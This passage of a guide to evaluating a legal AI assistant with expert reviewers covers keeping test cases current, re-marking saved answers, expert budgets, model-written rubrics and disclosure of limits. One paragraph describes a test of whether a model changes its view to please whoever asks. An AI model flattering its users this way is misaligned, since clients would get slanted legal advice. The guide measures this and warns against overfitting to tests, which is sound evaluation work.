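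The firm also needs to keep every answer the assistant gives in a test, so that a new judge can mark the old ones. Suppose the old version scored 80% with the old judge and the new version scores 84% with the new judge. If the new judge then marks the old version's saved answers and gives them 85%, the new version is one point worse, even though it first appeared to be four points better. The saved answers also need to be marked again when the specialist changes a rubric.

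### Keeping the cases up to date

Each case needs an owner and an expiry date, or nobody will notice that it has gone out of date. The record for the haulage case might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and version | Haulage agreement, version 3 |
| Owner | The logistics specialist |
| Governing law and date of advice | English law, 1 September 2026 |
| Expires | 1 September 2027, or after a relevant court decision |
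| Source | A client's complaint, with the details disguised |
| Status | Core case that must never fail |
| Last change | Now accepts "5% of the monthly fee" |

An expired case stays out of the score until its owner has checked it. If the owner leaves the firm, the case passes to another named person rather than to the team as a whole.

The whole set already has its own version number. Harvey locks each dataset after publishing it, so that changes in the score can't come from changes in the cases. The firm could number its sets 3.1, 3.2 and so on for corrections that leave every mark the same, and move to 4.0 when scores are no longer comparable.

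Keeping part of an evaluation set fixed lets the firm track progress, and regularly replacing some of the other cases stops the set from becoming easier and less relevant. The firm might keep 120 cases as a core and replace 20 of the other 80 each quarter. *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard* (Alexander, 2026) describes a fixed core that Thomson Reuters uses to track CoCounsel's performance over time. The company also rotates part of its test data.

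**Cases that every system passes** no longer help the firm choose between models. On BigLaw Bench, the scores of leading models rose from about 60% to 90% in under two years, and Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) announced more than five times as many data points, covering more countries, practice areas and research problems. Anthropic recommends that cases which have become easy "graduate" to the regression set. The firm should move them there instead of deleting them, because a future version may fail them again. Deleting a case makes sense when the law has changed, lawyers no longer do the task, or a newer case tests the same thing better.

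An old case can also be used to test something new. Harvey took questions on which its experts agreed and asked each one three times, once neutrally and once from each side of the deal, to see whether the model changed its view to please the person asking. The firm could ask about the haulage agreement first for the customer and then for the haulier. The model should give each side different negotiating advice but state the same £4,000 limit.

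**New cases from live failures.** In Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI*, a guide to automatic testing, the team responsible for an incident writes a test for it, and the test stays in the set permanently. At the firm, the associate who spots a bad answer saves it with the exact documents and versions, and the engineer repeats the request several times to see how often it fails. The specialist then disguises the case and writes the rubric, and the second reviewer checks both. The firm adds the new case to the next version of the set, never to a version being used in an ongoing comparison.

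Live failures over-represent the current version's weaknesses, as red teaming does, so some of the 20 new cases each quarter should come from a random sample of recent requests. Thomson Reuters also drops tests when its lawyers don't agree enough on them, but a firm that does this should first check whether the lawyers disagree about the law or the case is badly written.

### How the process goes wrong

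Even honest engineers gradually fit the assistant to the tests, much as they can fit a judge to the labels they tune it on. FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* describes an experiment where researchers repeatedly modified and retrained models and tested them on the same small dataset. Measured performance rose well above true performance. Restricting access to the test data reduced this inflation but made the results less certain. At the firm, the engineers could see only the total score on the held-out cases for each release. If the score on the visible cases rises from 80% to 90% while the held-out score stays at 79%, the assistant has mostly improved on the visible cases.

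Experts also stop reading carefully when the monthly sample starts to look like a formality. After six months of good results, the associates begin to approve answers after a glance. Anthropic advises teams to read a sample of transcripts every week and not to trust scores until somebody has looked at the details. The specialist can check whether the associates are reading carefully by including one answer with a planted error in each monthly sample. If nobody finds the error two months in a row, the firm should shorten the sample or give the work to someone else.

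The third mistake is comparing scores from tests that have changed, usually in a slide for management that puts last year's 80% beside this year's 75%. If the firm has retired 40 cases that every version passed, an unchanged assistant would fall from 80% (160 of 200) to 75% (120 of 160). New cases, a stricter rubric or another judge can have the same effect, and any of these changes can just as easily hide a real decline. A chart of progress should therefore show only the core cases, marked by one judge against one version of the rubrics. When the judge or the rubrics change, the engineer re-marks the saved answers and redraws the whole line.

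## What to do when experts are few or costly, and what stays untested

The checks described so far need several lawyers, but many firms can spare only a week or two of expert time for the whole job. These firms have to decide which checks to shorten and whether less qualified people or models can do part of the work.

Published costs vary widely. For JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues valued an hour from lawyers at large law firms at $1,000 and an hour from lawyers hired through a data company at $125. At those rates, the 242 hours of marking were worth about $48,500, but nobody paid this sum because the law-firm lawyers worked for free. These figures imply that the law-firm lawyers supplied about 21 of the hours but more than two fifths of the value. Unell and colleagues cite a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists doing labelling tasks that can take several hours.

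Some legal benchmarks paid much less. The experts who validated *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations, earned about $40 to $60 an hour. Those who worked on *KoBLEX* (2025), a set of questions on Korean law, earned 40,000 won, or about $30. *LexRubric* paid each expert between $44.10 and $73.50 for one reference answer and its rubric. A firm that uses its own lawyers should count the fees those lawyers would otherwise have earned, which may be closer to $1,000 an hour.

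### A budget of 60 hours

Suppose the firm can spare 60 expert hours before its first release. That is worth $7,500 at the lower JudgmentBench rate and $60,000 at the higher one. It could divide the time like this:

| Work | Hours | What the hours cover | What a cut would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing 50 cases | 25 | Four contract reviews at three hours each, 16 altered versions of those contracts at half an hour, and 30 look-ups at ten minutes | With 25 cases, the margin around an 80% pass rate grows from 11 points to 16 |
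| Second review | 10 | An hour for each of the four contracts and about eight minutes for every other case | Wrong reference answers survive, and engineers try to fix answers that were right |
| Double rating | 10 | Two associates each mark 50 answers, at six minutes an answer | Nobody knows whether the score depends on who did the marking |
| Release checks | 10 | A lawyer reads 40 answers closely, at 15 minutes each | Errors that no criterion covers reach clients |
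| Disputes | 5 | The partner settles 20 disputed marks, at 15 minutes each | Conflicting marks stay in the score, or the more persistent associate wins |

The 11-point margin is too narrow, because 20 of the 50 cases come from four contracts. If the firm still has to save time, it should probably cut the double rating first. Letting one associate mark the 30 look-ups alone would save three hours and lose little, since two lawyers will rarely disagree about a notice period. The second review is the worst thing to cut, because one wrong reference answer can cause every correct answer to that case to be marked wrong.

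Research on labelling budgets offers some support for this order. According to work cited in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), a large budget can be better spent on new items than on marking the same items again, at least for two-way comparisons under certain assumptions. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests sending extra raters to the items most likely to divide opinion. But *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that allowing for individual raters' habits increases the number of raters needed, from 40 to 100 per item in one dataset, which is more than any law firm can afford. Two associates can show whether their standards differ, but averaging their ratings does not give the profession's view.

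### Criticising answers instead of writing them

Writing is the largest item in the budget. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal, 2026) describes a Microsoft method that reduces this cost. Experts criticise model-written answers, and another model rewrites them. The team tried it on business briefs about listed companies, with questions such as how a company's strategy has changed over ten years.

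1. Three chat models with web access answered each of 520 questions.
2. A total of 411 finance professionals compared the three answers side by side. They chose the best one, wrote what they liked about it and what would improve it, and said whether the question was relevant to their job. This produced 3,853 critiques.
3. A model condensed the critiques into themes, which the team used to strengthen a draft rubric. The main themes were depth, brevity, structure, summaries and citations.
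4. A model rewrote 1,257 of the answers in two ways. One version followed the written critiques. For the other, the model saw only which answer had won the vote and had to work out why.
5. For 50 of the questions, 100 other professionals rated the winning original and its two rewrites from 1 to 10, without knowing which was which.

| | Original | Rewritten from critiques | Rewritten from votes |
|---|---|---|---|
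| Mean rating | 6.87 | 7.33 | 7.29 |
| Median rating | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Questions on which it had the highest mean | 18 | 22 | 10 |

Both improvements are statistically significant but small, at about a fifth of the standard deviation of the original ratings. The difference between the two rewrites could easily be due to chance, so on average the written critiques may have added little to the votes. Their suggestions for improvement averaged 12 words, and nearly a third were blank or no longer than five words. The vote-based rewrite was better at removing irrelevant material, and cut one answer from 1,643 words to 478.

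Weak answers gained the most from being rewritten, up to 4 points, while answers originally rated 9 or 10 lost 2.2 points on average. Ling and colleagues attribute the losses to unnecessary restructuring of answers that were already good. Chance probably explains part of the pattern. Only about ten people rated each question, so some originals must have scored 9 or 10 partly by luck, and their rewrites would tend to score lower even if the quality had not changed. Ratings also fell on questions about compliance and legal risk, the closest to a law firm's work, from 7.73 to 7.22 with critiques and 7.32 with votes, but each version had only 37 ratings. A firm that uses the method should rewrite only the answers that experts consider poor.

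Ling and colleagues estimate that an expert needs two to four hours to write such an answer and less than five minutes to criticise a set of three. But each question received about seven critiques, which took 15 to 22 minutes of expert time at two to three minutes each. At $15 for ten critiques, that cost about $11 a question. The saving is still large, but nobody compared the rewrites with expert-written answers, so the study does not show that they are as good.

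The participants' expertise only partly matched the questions. They regularly read or wrote business briefs, but the team did not require deep knowledge of accounting or valuation. In the blind test, raters said 70.6% of the questions they saw were relevant to their job. On those questions, the critique-based version scored 0.53 points higher than the original, compared with 0.29 points higher on the rest. People with less relevant experience may be less able to notice an improvement, but this difference could also be due to chance.

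Partly matched experts can judge well enough whether a brief is useful and well organised, but Ling and colleagues advise against relying on the method where facts or figures need precise checking. General commercial lawyers could use the method to improve the assistant's summaries for clients. It would work poorly in the haulage case, because lawyers who compare answers this quickly are unlikely to open Schedule 3.

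### Turning existing checklists into rubrics

Thomson Reuters saves time by reusing work that its lawyers have already done. Its guidance service, Practical Law, has more than 650 editors, who write checklists of the steps and legal points in common tasks. According to *The brains behind the bot* (Ashraf, 2025), the engineers behind CoCounsel use these checklists as first-pass rubrics where a relevant one exists. Software grades early versions of a feature against the checklist, and legal experts grade the feature only after the engineers have improved it. One engineer says this saves "days or weeks". Ashraf, who heads product for part of CoCounsel, does not report how closely the checklist grades match those of lawyers.

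A checklist describes a type of task rather than a particular case. A checklist for supply agreements might include sole-remedy wording as something for the marker to look for, but the logistics specialist would still have to add that the wording is in Schedule 3 and limits the client to £4,000 a month.

The evaluation may also be circular, because Practical Law supplies the checklists and also provides CoCounsel with legal knowledge. If a checklist leaves out a point, CoCounsel may leave it out too and still get full marks. The law firm can reduce this risk by using checklists that its assistant cannot search.

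### Students and trained non-experts

Students can write realistic questions. For *LexPilot* (2026), a test of how models advise lay people on Chinese civil cases, 16 undergraduates drafted 800 requests for advice at $7 an hour, or $560 in total. Half of the students had no legal training, which may have helped, since real clients leave out facts that a lawyer would mention. Two experts with master's degrees in law then checked whether each request was complete. Each earned $15 an hour and worked 15 hours, about a minute per request.

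Students can also help with marking, but the evidence is thinner. *AIReg-Bench* used law students and graduates as well as qualified lawyers, after a training session, because too few people both knew the EU's AI Act and had time for a long marking job. Two of the six markers had strong biases in opposite directions, and leaving them out would have raised agreement (alpha) from 0.651 to 0.786. This does not prove that students mark worse, since qualified experts can differ just as much, as the psychiatrists did on boundaries. Students working for course credit may be slower. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a project on labelling opinions in text, students took several weeks, while crowd workers finished each study within two days.

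Trained non-experts do best when they only have to recognise something. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) cites research on pathology images in which the accuracy of pooled labels levelled off after about six non-pathologists had marked each area. Adding more non-experts cannot supply knowledge that none of them has. A paralegal could check whether an answer gives the £4,000 limit, but could not judge whether its negotiating advice is sound.

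### Models as markers and authors of criteria

In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models against labels that experts had already agreed on. With ordinary prompting methods, accuracy on contract clauses ranged from 80.5% to 86.5%. On another legal task, identifying the function of passages in court decisions, it ranged from 37.5% to 47.5%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would very likely do better. But the gap between the two tasks is another reason to test a model separately on each kind of marking.

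Models can also write the criteria, at almost no cost. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, put the price of a model-written rubric at $0.02, against $29.50 for one by a clinician. The rubrics were for grading notes that an AI system writes after a medical consultation. The researchers used each rubric to rank ten notes per case and measured how well the rankings agreed, with 1 as perfect agreement:

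| Versions of the system | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's and a model's |
|---|---|---|
| First four | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| Last three | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

The model's rubrics caught up partly because the clinicians' rubrics began to agree less with each other. The median score had risen from about 84% to 95%, which left little difference between the notes' scores. Shah and colleagues also point out that two rubrics can produce the same ranking while checking different things.

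Model-written rubrics seem more useful for detecting damage to an answer than for guiding improvements. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) had a model edit answers to 105 HealthBench questions so that each answer failed every criterion in a model-written rubric. The edited answers lost 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had met. The researchers then had the answers edited to meet every model-written criterion instead. With the best of three rubric-writing models, the answers gained only 11% of the expert criteria that the originals had missed, and with the other two there was no clear gain.

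A law firm could therefore use model-written rubrics to check whether an update has made answers much worse, but engineers should not use them as a target for improving the assistant. The experiment does not show that such a rubric would catch a single wrong figure, because an answer that fails every criterion is bad in many ways.

Model-written rubrics also omit criteria that people include. In *RubricBench* (2026), the best method started from general criteria chosen by people and recovered 53.8% of the criteria that people had written. In one case, an answer to an impossible request passed a model-written rubric because the rubric required the right software tools but not an admission that the job could not be done.

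*FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise for financial research. Experts write general guidance once on what counts as evidence, how to calculate figures and how to allocate points. For each new question, one model researches the expected figures and drafts a rubric. A model from another company then reopens every source and repeats the calculations. If the models cannot produce a valid rubric, a person steps in.

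On three finance benchmarks, the method included the figures from the experts' rubrics more often than any rival that Lee and colleagues tested. The law firm's partner could similarly write a rule such as "convert every limit on a remedy into pounds a month" and have models apply it to new contracts. A lawyer would still need to check a sample, because both models might overlook the same schedule.

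### Small specialties, jurisdictions and languages

Substitutes for experts help little in fields with hardly any experts to write the guidance or check the results. The physics audit, for example, left 14 of CritPt's 70 challenges unreviewed because the team lacked specialists in those areas. In finance, Lee and colleagues found that three public benchmarks devote most of their questions to shares in listed companies, so a good score on them is weak evidence of ability with other kinds of investment.

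Adapting existing cases makes better use of a rare expert's time than starting from nothing. The plan for *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, allowed an hour of physicians' time per case, with 30 minutes for one physician to create it and 15 minutes for each of two reviewers. Paying the physicians for 80 cases cost about 860,000 yen. Legal cases may take longer, because a different governing law can reverse the right answer. If the firm handles a few Dutch contracts a year, it could pay a Dutch lawyer to adapt five of its existing cases and send all live Dutch work to a lawyer in the meantime.

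### Tasks that take hours to grade

Yang and colleagues encouraged their lawyers to spend no more than 20 minutes on each evaluation. That may be enough for a short memo, but not for a report on the 300 contracts of a company that a client wants to buy. If checking such a report took six hours, having two people each check 50 reports would take 600 hours, ten times the firm's whole budget.

The firm can check part of a report thoroughly instead of skimming all of it. A lawyer picks ten of the 300 contracts at random, reviews them without looking at the report, and then compares their findings with the report's. This can reveal omissions, unlike checking only the statements in the report. It will not show whether the report draws the right overall conclusion from the 300 contracts, and it will probably miss a problem that affects only one of them.

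### Judgment that experts cannot put into criteria

Shah and colleagues asked clinicians which judgments were hardest to turn into criteria. The clinicians named documenting treatment plans, identifying who was speaking, and the patient's emotions. In law, Yang and colleagues suspect that rubrics miss persuasive force and strategic judgment, but their experiment could not separate this from ordinary weaknesses in their rubrics.

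If several lawyers separately write that they prefer one negotiating letter because it gives the haulier an easy way to concede, the specialist can turn that reason into a rubric criterion. The firm should keep preferences that nobody can explain out of the rubric and report them as preferences.

### Confidential work

*AIReg-Bench* tests whether models can judge companies' compliance documents. Almost no real ones are public, so a model wrote all 120 excerpts. Legal experts gave the excerpts a median plausibility rating of 4 out of 5, but plausible excerpts may still lack the mistakes that real companies make.

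A better test would take place inside an organisation that holds real documents. Its own lawyers would mark the answers, and it would share only the totals. Outsiders would then have to trust the marking, but they could at least supply a few invented cases to see whether the organisation's lawyers mark them as other lawyers would.

### Harm that appears only later

Shah and colleagues measured how faithfully notes recorded a consultation, but they didn't measure what happened to the patients afterwards. A law firm has the same problem, because if the assistant misses the sole-remedy sentence, the client may not find out until deliveries start to fail two years later.

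The firm can save each answer with the version of the system that produced it, then pick 40 contract reviews at random after a year and ask the clients whether any term has surprised them. This would catch some late harm, but it may miss problems that arise in the later years of a three-year agreement, and a sample of 40 will usually miss a rare disaster. A quicker check is to ask a specialist to imagine that the contract has gone badly wrong and look for the clause responsible.

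### Answers better than the reviewer's own

Experts' own answers are an unreliable guide to the best possible answer. Skalnes and colleagues compared physicians' answers with deliberately poor ones from a small model told to satisfy the rubric for an unrelated question. The physician's answer scored higher under the expert-written rubrics only about 60% of the time. Either many of the physicians' answers were weak or the rubrics failed to identify good ones, and either would be a problem for anyone using those answers or rubrics as the standard. In law, Thomson Reuters' attorneys often preferred CoCounsel's work to the expert's reference answer.

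A reviewer may therefore fail an answer because it goes beyond what they know. The best partial fix is to require sources and steps that the reviewer can check. A lawyer who would never have thought of an argument against the sole-remedy wording can still read the statute and decide whether the argument holds. A negotiating strategy is harder to check this way because each step is a matter of judgment, so the firm's lawyers may not be able to tell if the assistant's strategy is better than any they would devise.

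### What a report of results should disclose

The firm can state each limit in a sentence or two beside the score. These are invented examples:

| Gap | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Few available experts | English commercial lawyers wrote and marked every case. Nobody has tested the assistant on Dutch contracts or on documents in other languages. |
| Hours to grade | A lawyer fully reviewed 10 of the 300 contracts. Nobody checked the report's overall conclusions. |
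| Judgment outside the criteria | The score does not cover tone or negotiating strategy. In separate comparisons, lawyers preferred the new version in 31 of 50 cases. |
| Confidential work | Twenty contracts are real but disguised, and 30 are invented. Nobody outside the firm can repeat the test. |
| Later harm | The firm followed up 40 reviews after 12 months and learned of two missed terms. Most of the contracts are still running. |
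| Answers beyond the reviewer | Reviewers at first failed six answers that they accepted after checking the sources. They could not assess three others. |
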